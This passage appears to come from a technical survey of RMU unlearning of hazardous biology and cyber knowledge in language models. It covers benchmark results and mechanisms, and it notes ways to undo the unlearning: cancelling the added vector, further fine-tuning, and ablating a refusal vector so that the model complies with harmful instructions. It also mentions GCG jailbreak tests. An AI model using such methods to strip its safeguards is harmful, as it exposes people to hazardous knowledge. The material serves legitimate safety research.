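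The final scores are close to, but above, the 25% expected by chance. Zephyr scored 31.2% on the 1,273 biology questions, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and 28.2% on the cyber questions, with a margin of about 2 points. Both scores are therefore reliably above chance, but the excess need not reflect hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured 39.9% in biology for a model trained on filtered data, which is higher than all three unlearned models scored, though the comparison is loose because the models differ.

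The three older methods approach the problem in different ways:

- **LLMU** trains the model to make the forget texts less probable and to give random responses in their place, while keeping its predictions on normal text close to the original.
- **SCRUB** treats the original model as a teacher, and trains a copy to disagree with it on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set.
- **SSD** (Selective Synaptic Dampening) looks for weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, and shrinks them.

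LLMU, SSD and SCRUB all damaged Zephyr more than RMU did and removed less hazardous knowledge. LLMU removed 40% of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, but only 11% in biology. SSD removed 53% on MMLU and 35% in biology. SCRUB was the only one of the three to remove a larger share in biology (51%) than on MMLU (21%), but the model could barely hold a conversation afterwards. RMU removed 3% on MMLU.

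These were weak baselines, however. SCRUB and SSD come from image classification, where the person deleting data usually knows exactly which pictures to delete. Li and colleagues suggest that SCRUB may have done badly because it needs access to most of the relevant training data, which nobody has when the target is a whole subject. They searched over several settings for each method, but they tried the older methods only on the smallest model and did not include negative preference optimization in the comparison. The results show that RMU was a large improvement on what was available in early 2024, but not that training on activations is better in general than training on outputs.

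Dang and colleagues reproduced the main result on Zephyr-7B, using the same target layer, c and α as Li and colleagues. They measured 28.8% accuracy in both biology and cybersecurity and 56.8% on MMLU. RMU removed 90% of the above-chance accuracy in biology and 79% in cybersecurity, where their starting score was slightly lower, at 43.5%. Given differences of this size between runs, a two-point advantage of one method over another is weak evidence that it is better. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses RMU as one of its main baselines.

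### From CUT to RMU

RMU's simple procedure came late in the project. An earlier method, CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), was based on a more ambitious idea. The Center for AI Safety described it at the time as retraining a model to behave like a novice in dangerous subjects.

Li and colleagues began with a list of keywords, such as "penetration testing" (authorised attempts to break into a system). For each one they ran two short prompts through the frozen model, one telling the model that it was a novice at the subject and the other that it was an expert. They subtracted the expert activation from the novice activation and took the difference to represent the absence of knowledge. For each batch of hazardous text they picked one of these differences at random and used the target

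h_frozen + c · (h_novice − h_expert)

with c = 50. The retain loss had the same form as in RMU, and the training changed the same three layers.

RMU replaces CUT's novice direction with a random one and removes the original activation h_frozen from the target. Because of the second change, every hazardous token has the same target. Suppose two hazardous tokens have the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and CUT adds (3, 4) to each. Their CUT targets are (6, 5) and (4, 7), which are as far apart as the original activations. With the numbers from the earlier example, the RMU target for both tokens is (3.9, 5.2). If a model reached its RMU targets exactly, all hazardous tokens would have the same activation at the target layer, so the later layers could not distinguish between them.

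In their announcement of CUT, Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", and that even jailbreaking could not bring it out. They tested jailbreaking with GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a request. On the original Yi-34B the search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps, while on the unlearned model it still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. But the test covered only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. Probes recovered little from the unlearned models, but further training restored the cyber score, which is hard to reconcile with complete removal.

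Li and colleagues then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see what it contributes. They attributed CUT's success to the larger norm of the activations on hazardous text, not to the novice direction, even though the idea of steering a model toward ignorance had motivated the method. Because the direction did not matter, the keywords and paired prompts were unnecessary, and Li and colleagues presented the simpler RMU in the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

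The two methods' WMDP scores are not directly comparable because the team removed several hundred questions between the two versions. The three harmless tests built from MMLU allow a fairer comparison, since Zephyr-7B starts from the same scores in both versions.

| Subject to remove | Original (%) | After CUT (%) | After RMU (%) | All of MMLU after CUT (%) | All of MMLU after RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
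| Physics | 38.8 | 22.2 | 27.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 | 22.9 | 27.8 | 50.8 | 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 | 29.0 | 27.3 | 56.1 | 55.0 |

RMU and CUT both bring accuracy on the chosen subject close to chance. The score on all of MMLU falls from its original 58.6%, and part of this fall is intended because the average includes the removed subject. RMU preserves more general knowledge than CUT when the subject is physics or law, and slightly less when it is economics. On this evidence, the simplification did not make the method worse overall, which supports the conclusion that the novice direction contributed little.

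RMU can remove hazardous answers using many different directions, but the choice of direction can change how the model behaves in other respects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with a direction associated with truthfulness and tested the result on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. The models still unlearned, as the ablations would predict, and they also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

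## Why scrambled activations stop the model from answering

RMU doesn't change a model's later layers, yet those layers stop producing correct answers about hazardous subjects. Li and colleagues attributed the method's success to the length of the activations rather than their direction, and suggest that later layers have difficulty processing unusually long activations. Other researchers have since traced the disturbance through the network, and the added vector accounts for much of the lost accuracy, though perhaps not all of it.

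### A hazardous prompt, layer by layer

In Zephyr-7B, the unchanged layers before layer 5 already produce different activations for different subjects. After unlearning, the MLP keys in layers 5 to 7 that respond to a hazardous subject add a large vector to the residual stream. The layers from 8 on still have their original weights, and they apply the same computation as before to an input unlike those they were trained on.

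Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai looked for these steps in 2024. They ran a few hazardous prompts through Zephyr-7B before and after RMU and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The two models' activations were much alike until the input of layer 8, where their cosine similarity collapsed and the norm of the unlearned model's activations jumped. RMU trains three layers, but most of the visible change appears at the output of the last one.

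Li and colleagues recorded the norms of Yi-34B's activations during training. After about 200 updates, the norms became far larger on hazardous texts but stayed close to their original values on general biology papers and ordinary computing texts, even though the retain loss used only Wikipedia text. The model had therefore learned at least a rough distinction between hazardous and ordinary technical writing.

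The vector can appear abruptly within a prompt. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) compares the activations of all the tokens in one multiple-choice biology question. At layer 7 of the unlearned Zephyr, nearly all tokens from the first part of a certain technical term onward had activations with cosine similarities above 0.8 to one another, and these were quite different from the activations of earlier tokens. The main exceptions were the chat format's special tokens near the end of the prompt. The original model showed no such pattern. Many of the affected tokens were harmless words, so attention had presumably carried information about the term forward to them. Some harmless health questions trigger the same effect.

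Length matters partly because Zephyr, like most current transformers, rescales each activation to a standard size before every attention and MLP computation. Suppose an activation has length 1 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The sum has length √26, or about 5.1. After rescaling, the original activation contributes at about a fifth of its usual strength, and the added vector makes up nearly all of the input. The original information is still present but has little influence on which keys respond.

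The resulting text is gibberish. In one of Arditi and Chughtai's examples, the unlearned model answered a biology question with the word "The", repeated between long runs of blank lines. It answered a cybersecurity question with a string of unrelated short words.

### The scores that follow from a fixed activation

Dang and colleagues turned this picture into a mathematical argument. Their Assumption 1 is that in a well-unlearned model, every token of a hazardous text has the activation

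h = c·u + ε

at the target layer. Here c·u is the target vector and ε is a small error, whose entries follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance η. Let g stand for everything the later layers compute, and W for the unembedding matrix. The scores for the next token are then W · g(c·u + ε). Because ε is small, a first-order expansion gives

g(c·u + ε) ≈ g(c·u) + J·ε

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of the input changes slightly. A linear function of normally distributed numbers also has a normal distribution, so

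scores ~ Normal( W·g(c·u), η · W·J·Jᵀ·Wᵀ )

The first term is the mean of the scores. The second is their covariance, which describes how widely each score varies and how the scores vary together.

Dang and colleagues interpret this as randomness, meaning that the scores vary, the model has low confidence in any one token, and it writes wrong or nonsensical answers. But the formula fits a different reading at least as well. The mean does not depend on the prompt, so if ε is as small as they assume, the scores stay close to that mean for every hazardous prompt, and the model should produce nearly the same output each time.

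Suppose the two leading tokens have mean scores of 5 and 4, and the error shifts each score independently. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the first token scores higher on practically every prompt. If the standard deviation is 2, the second token scores higher on about 36% of prompts. The output looks random only in the second case, where the later layers have turned a small error into a large one. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that g is too nonlinear to fully analyze how much it amplifies the error.

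The error also stands for whatever the text contributes beyond the target vector, so the same prompt produces the same error each time. Dang and colleagues suggest that a larger c could make the scores more random because the variance of c·u grows with c². However, RMU draws u only once, before training, so that variance describes differences between models unlearned with different random vectors, not how one model's scores vary between prompts.

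Measurements support Assumption 1 only in part. Dang and colleagues compared u with Zephyr's activations on the hazardous texts and found that the cosine similarity rose with c and peaked near 1 at the larger values. But they define h as the average over all tokens in a text, and averaging cancels much of the difference between tokens.

The figure of 0.8 for individual tokens gives an idea of how much this matters. If two activations share the vector c·u, and each also has an unrelated remainder of length s, their cosine similarity is about

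c² / (c² + s²)

This equals 0.8 when s is half of c. Individual tokens could therefore have non-negligible remainders, up to half as long as the target vector. A token with a remainder of that length would have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with u, but the average of 500 such tokens would have a similarity above 0.999.

The later layers also make the tokens more distinct again. For the question examined in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, the typical similarity between tokens fell to about 0.3. This could not happen if all the tokens had identical activations at layer 7, because attention computes weighted averages, and an average of identical values is that same value. The differences must come from the remainders and from the tokens before the technical term, which never received the vector. So the later layers still get some information about the prompt.

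### Constant, random or uncertain output

A model that scores near 25% on WMDP may be answering at random or always picking the same letter. Always picking the same letter also scores 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports the perplexity of the unlearned model's text, a measure of how hard the text is to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The unlearned Zephyr continued the WMDP biology questions for 50 tokens. The average perplexity of these continuations, measured with the original Zephyr, was 19.1 for plain prompts and 70.0 for prompts in chat format. Tokens drawn at random from Zephyr's vocabulary of 32,000 would have a perplexity of at least 32,000. The gibberish is therefore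 far from random, probably because it repeats itself so much.

In the reverse comparison, the unlearned model assigned very low probability to sensible text. Continuations written by the original model had a perplexity of about 2,370 under the unlearned model, roughly 1,600 times as high as under the original model.

To look for low confidence directly, Dang and colleagues had Zephyr write 30 tokens in response to each of the 3,260 biology and cyber questions. They recorded the highest score at every step, which they call MaxLogit. RMU shifted the distribution of these values downward and made it narrower and closer to a normal curve. The researchers take the downward shift as evidence that the model assigns lower confidence to the tokens it writes.

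The narrower spread suggests that the scores depend less on the prompt, as they would if the output were nearly constant. The downward shift does not by itself show that the model is less confident, because probabilities depend on the differences between scores, not on their level. With only two tokens to choose from, scores of 10 and 8 give the first a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 4 and 2. The maximum could therefore fall without any loss of confidence if the other scores fell by the same amount, and MaxLogit does not measure those scores.

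Even a real loss of confidence need not resemble the uncertainty of a model that lacks the knowledge. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tested this in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, using a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They made the model unlearn easy science questions and trained a probe to predict from its activations whether its answers were right. They then tested the probe on the original model with a mixture of easy and difficult questions. If the artificial uncertainty resembled the real kind, the probe should have predicted when the original model was likely to be wrong. Unlearning by gradient ascent reduced the error in the probe's confidence estimates from 0.230 to 0.077, but RMU reduced it only to 0.172. The RMU probe was also no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a probe trained without unlearning. The test used only 400 questions,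 but it is a reason not to treat a lower score as evidence that the model detects a gap in its knowledge.

Near-constant output would help explain why GCG, the automated jailbreak search, failed against RMU in Li and colleagues' test. GCG uses gradients to estimate which change to the prompt would make the desired answer more probable. Under Assumption 1, changing a token hardly changes the activation at the target layer, so the gradients are close to zero and barely guide the search. Dang and colleagues present this as the reason for RMU's robustness. However, the argument applies only to prompts that still trigger the vector. A search can also fail for lack of useful gradients even if all the knowledge remains in the weights.

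If RMU works by detecting a subject and then adding a large vector, researchers should be able to get a similar result without training the model's weights. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* tests this using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation down into features, each with its own direction. Whenever one of the selected biology features became active, the researchers added a large vector along its direction, which lowered accuracy on the biology questions. When they used random directions instead, the unlearning in gemma-2-2b-it became much weaker and the model's general predictions worsened more, but in another model the random directions worked just as well. RMU may depend less on the direction because it also trains the weights that produce the vector.

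### The sensitivity of later layers to noise

If a large vector confuses the layers above it, its effect should depend on where it enters. Dang and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call noise sensitivity:

Φ = ‖g(h + ξ) − g(h)‖² / ‖g(h)‖²

Here h is the average activation on the hazardous texts, ξ is a fixed noise vector, and g is the computation from one layer to a later one. If the output of g is (10, 0) without noise and (10, 3) with it, Φ is 9/100, or 0.09.

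Dang and colleagues found that noise sensitivity fell with depth in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. This is probably partly because activations grow longer as each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of them. In Zephyr, activations on the hazardous texts were shorter than 6.5, the usual value of c, in the early layers, but longer in the middle and later ones. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked when the target layer was between 3 and 10 but not later. They therefore designed Adaptive RMU, which scales the target vector to the length of the original activation.

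In the unlearned Zephyr, layer 8's sensitivity to noise at layer 7 fell to a minimum. This fits the idea that one long vector already dominates the activation, so a little more noise makes hardly any difference.

Dang and colleagues also tried to derive the best value of c from this analysis. They treated the difference between the target vector and the original activation as the noise, replaced g with its Jacobian J, and looked for the value of c that minimises Φ. Leaving out the small error, the result is

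c = (J·u) · (J·h) / ‖J·u‖²

In the earlier two-dimensional example, h is (3, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8). If J leaves vectors unchanged, the formula gives c = 2.6. At that length, the target vector is closest to the original activation and so disturbs the later layers least. RMU works by disturbing those layers, so the formula is a poor guide to choosing c. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, a larger c lowered accuracy on WMDP more, but too large a c also damaged general knowledge. Their measurements of noise sensitivity are still useful for understanding which layers RMU can disturb.

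### A shallow part and a deeper part

Arditi and Chughtai measured how much of the lost accuracy the added vector explains. In their account, RMU has a shallow part, the large added vector that dominates the residual stream, and a deeper part, which still prevents correct answers when the vector is gone. To separate the two, they cancelled the vector's direction in the unlearned Zephyr and tested the model on WMDP again. This recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Based on Li and colleagues' scores, that is a rise from 31% to about 54% in biology and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity.

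Most of the model's activations returned close to their original direction and length, and its answers became coherent again, but some differed from the original model's answers. On one biology question, the model replied fluently but got a fact wrong that the original model had got right. Coherent text alone therefore does not show that the knowledge has returned.

The experiment also shows that Assumption 1 does not hold exactly. If every hazardous token had exactly the activation c·u, cancelling that direction would leave no information to identify the right answer. Cancelling it restored much of the accuracy, so information from the prompt must have survived in the other directions. The forget loss trains the model to replace the original activation with the target vector, but the result is closer to adding the target vector to the original activation.

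*Watch the Weights* (2025) repeated the test on the same unlearned Zephyr, using a different method to find the direction, and reported recovering 76.92% in biology and 38.61% in cybersecurity. It describes these as percentages of the model's "original" performance, but 38.61% of Zephyr's original cybersecurity score would be an accuracy of only 17%, well below chance, so the figures are almost certainly shares of the lost accuracy that was recovered. If so, they differ from Arditi and Chughtai's results by at most about two points of accuracy in each subject, which is within the margin of error.

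For the deeper part, Arditi and Chughtai proposed an explanation based on the MLPs. The RMU code they examined changes W₂ but not W₁, so the same keys respond to hazardous text as before. The corresponding columns of W₂ now write the added vector, and they may have lost the contributions that once helped the model to answer. Cancelling the vector would not restore those contributions. Arditi and Chughtai ran some preliminary experiments on this idea, but the results were inconclusive.

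The forget loss does contain a push of this kind, which moves an activation along c·u − h, or (0.9, 4.2) in the two-dimensional example. The push has a component of length 3.9 along u and one of length 1.8 at right angles to it. The first adds the target vector. The second reduces whatever the original activation contained in other directions, and cancelling u would not undo it. Training can probably learn to add one vector to the activations for all hazardous text more easily than it can learn to erase the rest, because erasing requires a different correction for each token. This would explain why the added vector accounts for so much of the effect, but no one has measured how much of the original activation the second component removes in Zephyr.

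The deeper part may also be smaller than these results suggest. In a related experiment, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports recovered scores of 64.9% in biology and about 41% in cybersecurity, compared with 64.4% and 42.6% for the original model. This recovery is nearly complete, which leaves little of the loss to attribute to repurposed neurons. Some of the gap that Arditi and Chughtai observed may have arisen because they cancelled the vector imperfectly.

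Li and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. One of RMU's developers replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the work had mainly addressed served models, whose users cannot access the activations to cancel anything. The developer welcomed the test against a wider range of attackers and wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. Another author pointed out that the paper had already reported one weakness of open models, which is that further training can recover cyber knowledge.

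## Changing the direction, size and layer of the push

Li and colleagues gave RMU a random direction, a fixed length c and a target layer about a quarter of the way through the model. Other researchers have since varied all three, and some have replaced the squared distance in the loss. Their experiments help with tuning and also test Li and colleagues' claim that RMU works by making activations longer, whatever the direction.

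### A target that grows with the activation

With the coefficient c fixed at 6.5, RMU works on Zephyr-7B only at target layers 3 to 10, where activations on hazardous text have norms below c. Dang and colleagues found that these norms rose toward 6.5 during training. At layers 11 to 31, the norms hardly changed and the forget loss never converged.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the original activation h is at right angles to u. Before training, the forget loss is c² + ‖h‖². If the model learns to add c·u but leaves h in place, the loss falls to ‖h‖², and only erasing h can bring it down to zero. Adding the vector therefore achieves this share of the possible reduction:

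c² / (c² + ‖h‖²)

The share is 90% if c is three times as long as h, and 10% if the ratio is reversed. At the later layers, most of the loss therefore depends on erasing something different for each token, and three trained layers probably cannot learn to do that without disturbing ordinary text.

Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues designed to solve this problem, uses the target

β · ‖h_frozen‖ · u

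where h_frozen is the original model's activation, averaged over the tokens of a text, and β is a fixed number. The direction is the same for every text, but the length varies. With β = 5, the target is always five times as long as the original activation, and adding it achieves 25/26 of the possible reduction, or 96%, at any layer.

The scaling also makes it easier to use one retain weight, α, at different layers. Suppose α is 1200, the hazardous activation is again at right angles to u, and an ordinary activation has the same length. With β = 5, an ordinary activation that drifts by about 15% of its length adds as much to the loss as the hazardous one does at the start, at any layer. With c fixed at 6.5, the corresponding drift is about 19% for activations of length 1, but only 3% for activations of length 19.5.

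At layer 7 of Zephyr, Adaptive RMU with β = 5 scored 23.7% in biology, 26.5% in cybersecurity and 55.0% on MMLU, compared with 28.8%, 28.8% and 56.8% for RMU. The lower biology score is a doubtful gain because RMU's score was already well below the 39.9% that O'Brien and colleagues measured for a model trained on filtered data. The further five-point drop therefore probably reflects little additional loss of hazardous knowledge, and the MMLU score was 1.8 points lower than RMU's.

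At a single layer, the adaptive rule is little more than a different choice of c. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* used β = 3 on the same model and layer, and the advantage disappeared. Adaptive RMU averaged 28.6% on biology and cyber and scored 56.7% on MMLU, compared with 28.2% and 56.8% for RMU.

The adaptive rule matters more when the layer varies. Dang and colleagues found that, averaged over layers 3 to 10, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than RMU in biology and 3.6 points more in cybersecurity. Over layers 11 to 31, the differences were 15.6 points in biology and 9.6 in cybersecurity. Even if Adaptive RMU brought average biology accuracy down to 25% over the early layers, RMU's average there would be about 38%, so RMU's unlearning was far from complete at some of those layers.

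Results for three other models are less consistent. The table shows biology accuracy after Adaptive RMU at four target layers, with MMLU accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Original | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 (62.0) | 29.3 (60.0) | 65.2 (61.5) | 35.5 (61.3) | 69.6 (61.9) |
| Yi-6B | 64.8 (60.0) | 26.1 (56.5) | 26.0 (57.0) | 30.3 (45.4) | 39.2 (59.4) |
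| Mistral-7B | 67.3 (58.7) | 26.3 (55.7) | 37.7 (55.9) | 27.4 (56.7) | 57.5 (58.6) |

Layer 7 works well in all three models, but elsewhere the results change abruptly from one layer to the next, so a single β does not suit every layer. In Yi-6B, biology accuracy was 26.1% when the target was layer 7, 63.3% for layer 8 and 26.2% for layer 9. In Mistral-7B, targeting layer 11 gave good unlearning but cut MMLU accuracy to 35.1%.

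Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose β by trying 2, 3, 5 and 10, so the rule simplifies the search, but they still had to search. The settings also don't carry over to other subjects. Using Adaptive RMU at layer 7 to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr reduced accuracy on the rest of MMLU from 58.9% to 39.4%. When they replaced Wikipedia with the WMDP retain texts, the model forgot almost nothing at most layers. It forgot most at layers 6 and 10, but there MMLU accuracy fell to about 30%.

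A longer push also makes a model more fragile. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with the name of a virus common in the forget set. The unlearned models' accuracy on these questions tended to fall as c or β increased. Deeper layers need a longer target, so this is a reason to choose an early layer.

### Adding a vector instead of replacing the activation

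The same paper tests a random steering variant, with the target

h_frozen + c·ε

where ε is a random direction of length 1. Like CUT, RMU's predecessor, random steering shifts the activations of hazardous tokens and keeps the differences between them, which RMU's common target would erase.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, h is (3, 1) and the target vector is (3.9, 5.2). If both methods use that vector, the forget losses for three possible outcomes are:

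| Activation after training | RMU | Random steering |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), unchanged | 18.45 | 42.25 |
| (3.9, 5.2), original replaced by the vector | 0 | 10 |
| (6.9, 6.2), vector added to the original | 10 | 0 |

Erasing the original activation lowers RMU's loss but raises the random steering loss. A model that fits the random steering target perfectly keeps all the original information at the target layer, and subtracting one constant vector would recover the original activation.

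Random steering lacks RMU's incentive to erase the original activation, but the two methods score almost the same on WMDP and MMLU. With c = 10 at layer 7 of Zephyr, random steering brought average WMDP accuracy to 28.4% and MMLU to 56.6%, compared with 28.2% and 56.8% for RMU. The incentive could still affect how much an attacker can recover, which these benchmarks do not measure.

RMU's random directions all share a large upward shift, so RMU's results alone don't show whether the shift is necessary. Random steering succeeds with ε drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, which shows that unlearning doesn't depend on the shift.

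The direction has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* tested this on Zephyr with a target of the same form. With a fixed random vector, WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every update, it fell only to 53.1%, and the activations on hazardous text kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals. Matching the average of many targets minimizes a squared loss, and the average of h_frozen + c·ε over all directions is h_frozen. RMU's u should be less sensitive to redrawing, since the average of many such vectors still has a length of about 0.87.

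### Measuring the angle instead of the distance

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, from May 2026, replaces both squared distances in RMU with cosine similarities. Summed over tokens, the losses are

forget loss = 1 − cos(h_updated, c·u)

retain loss = 1 − cos(h_updated, h_frozen)

The length c is no longer needed. The researchers expected direction to matter more than exact position, both for forgetting and for preserving other knowledge. Their retain loss allows ordinary activations to grow or shrink as long as their direction stays the same.

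The cosine between the activation h = (3, 1) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) is 0.82. The push from the forget loss is (−0.06, 0.17), at right angles to h, so a small step turns the activation and barely lengthens it. RMU's push on the same activation is proportional to (0.9, 4.2), which both turns and lengthens it.

A model trained with the cosine loss may still end up with long activations. If it turns an activation by adding a perpendicular vector, that vector has to be about twice as long as the original activation to reach a cosine of 0.90 with u, and about five times as long to reach 0.98. The model's WMDP score cannot show whether this happened.

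The method also learns the retain weight α during training. At each step, a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE adjusts α toward values that lower the total loss. The researchers chose to learn α because the best value varied greatly between models. In their toxicity experiments, the learned value ended at 78 for Mistral and 0.41 for Olmo. However, the retain loss is never negative, so reducing α always lowers the total loss at that moment, even if it leaves ordinary text with less protection.

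The method was tested on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each result was scored by multiplying the chance-adjusted MMLU accuracy by a measure of unlearning that rises as WMDP accuracy falls toward chance.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
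| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

An untouched model scores almost 0.3, and a Mistral model that lost all its hazardous knowledge and nothing else would score only about 0.46. By that standard, the cosine method did very well on Mistral but made only a small difference on Qwen. Llama scored zero, which means that its MMLU accuracy fell to chance or below, so the method wiped out its general knowledge.

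The comparison probably understates how well the older methods work. Adaptive RMU scored zero on Mistral here, but Dang and colleagues' results for Mistral at layer 7 would give it about 0.40. RMU left the scores of Llama and Qwen unchanged, apparently also because of the settings used. The results show that a loss based on angle can work, though not reliably, but not that it is better than a well-tuned RMU.

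The same loss reduced toxic language by only 2–3%. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* attributes this to the way models represent toxicity. The researchers trained probes to recognise toxic text at different layers of Llama, and most pairs of probe directions had cosine similarities below 0.5. One target at one layer therefore misses most of the toxicity signal. They also cite evidence that this signal is strongest in the later layers, while the best-known work on factual recall points to earlier and middle layers.

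For toxicity, the forget loss instead squares the component of the last token's activation along a layer's probe direction, at each of nine layers spread from early to late. The loss is zero when the activation is perpendicular to every probe direction, so the model can keep the rest of the activation. This loss reduced toxicity by 6–24%, while changing only one or two layers had little effect. Another reason to use separate objectives is that gibberish is acceptable from a model with no knowledge of a weapon when the topic is that weapon, but a less toxic model still has to reply sensibly.

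### Directions that carry a meaning

If many directions work equally well for unlearning, a developer can choose one that means something to the model. *Beyond Forgetting* explores this with probes. For truthfulness, the researchers trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones by their activations at layer 7, and used its weights, scaled to length 1, as a concept vector v. They then defined two targets for hazardous text:

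addition: h_frozen + c·v

ablation: h_frozen − c·(h_frozen · v)·v

With c = 1, ablation would remove the activation's component along v. But the experiments used much larger values, such as 50 for truthfulness in Zephyr. At c = 50, the target reverses the component and makes it 49 times as large, so "ablation" pushes the activation away from the concept by an amount that depends on how much of the concept the text contains.

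The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that allows several correct answers. The WMDP result is the average of the biology and cyber scores.

| Target | Zephyr: TruthfulQA | MMLU | WMDP | Mistral: TruthfulQA | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 42.6 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU, random | 55.1 | 55.3 | 26.5 | 43.7 | 57.4 | 26.6 |
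| RMU, truth | 56.1 | 53.8 | 24.9 | 46.3 | 53.6 | 25.5 |
| Addition, random | 55.9 | 55.9 | 25.6 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 25.5 |
| Addition, truth | 62.3 | 54.9 | 28.2 | 49.9 | 53.0 | 25.0 |
| Ablation, random | 55.6 | 57.7 | 50.2 | 43.2 | 58.7 | 51.1 |
| Ablation, truth | 40.0 | 52.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 50.2 | 29.7 |

Adding the truth vector raised the score by 7.3 points in both models, while adding a random vector hardly changed it. Ablating the truth vector lowered the score. Using the truth vector in RMU also raised the score, but by less than adding it did. This difference may be partly due to the size of the push, since the listed value of c is 6.5 for RMU and 14 or 19 for addition.

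On TruthfulQA's open-ended version, adding the truth vector raised scores by an average of 5.3 points in Zephyr and 12.7 in Mistral. These scores measure overlap in wording with reference answers and seem less reliable than the multiple-choice scores. A probe trained on 3% of the available data could barely distinguish true from false (56.3% accuracy), yet adding its direction raised Zephyr's open-ended scores by an average of 10.6 points, twice the gain from the main probe. On the multiple-choice tests, its direction gained about half as much as the main probe's, as expected if the direction's meaning mattered.

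TruthfulQA is not about weapons, so a perfectly selective method would not have changed its scores. The retain loss holds activations in place only on Wikipedia text, and the concept vector evidently has some effect on other prompts. The effect can be very large. After unlearning with a refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused 100% of the harmless test instructions, up from 3.8%, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. Ablating the refusal vector lowered the model's refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is crude, but counting errors can't explain changes this large.

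Other vectors had equally specific effects. A vector derived from prompts that ask for a country's capital raised Zephyr's accuracy on that task from 24.6% to 69.0% when the prompt gave no instruction. A vector for French raised the share of Zephyr's replies that contained French from 22% to 51%. Unlearning still requires the training. Adding the truth vector to the original model as it ran, without training, improved TruthfulQA scores, but WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together.

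### How much depends on the norm

Li and colleagues' claim holds well for lowering WMDP scores at an early layer. Adding vectors for truthfulness, sentiment, refusal, bias or a language at layer 7 of Zephyr lowered the average WMDP score to between about 25% and 28%, as a random vector did. The push was large in these experiments. In the test with a fixed random vector, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations was 0.11, which corresponds to adding a perpendicular vector about nine times as long as the original activation.

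The ablation results in *Beyond Forgetting* also suggest that the size of the push matters. The paper argues that ablating a random direction fails to unlearn because it removes nothing related to a concept, but it may fail mainly because the push is too short. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with an activation of 4,096 entries, so even with c = 50 the push is shorter than the activation itself. If the random controls used the same c as the concept vectors they accompany, Zephyr's WMDP accuracy fell steadily as c rose: 52.1% at 40, 50.2% at 50, 47.9% at 68 and 37.7% at 120.

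Near the end of the network, direction also matters for unlearning. With layer 15 as the target and c = 35, the truth vector gave a WMDP score of 30.1% and a random vector gave 29.9%. At layer 30, which required c = 2,600, the truth vector lowered accuracy to 32.0%, but the random vector lowered it only to 47.9%. Few layers remain after layer 30 to turn a disturbance into wrong answers, so the disturbance probably has to lie in a direction those layers respond to. This result comes from one model and one concept, but it contradicts the idea that only the vector's length matters.

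The norm also does not indicate what else the model will do. A direction drawn evenly from all possible ones seems a safe default, because it is unlikely to match any particular concept. In 4,096 dimensions, a bound in the paper implies that its cosine with a given concept's direction is within 0.05 of zero at least 98.8% of the time. RMU's usual u is not drawn this way. It always lies about 30 degrees from the vector whose entries are all equal, so if that vector carries a meaning in some model, every run of RMU on that model pushes toward it.

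Even a properly random direction can damage the model in ways the usual benchmarks don't detect. In one run on Mistral-7B, adding a random vector lowered WMDP accuracy to 25.3% and left MMLU at 51.3%. But when the researchers asked the model to label positive film reviews as positive or negative, 93.2% of its answers were neither.

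## Editing selected features or redirecting activations at run time

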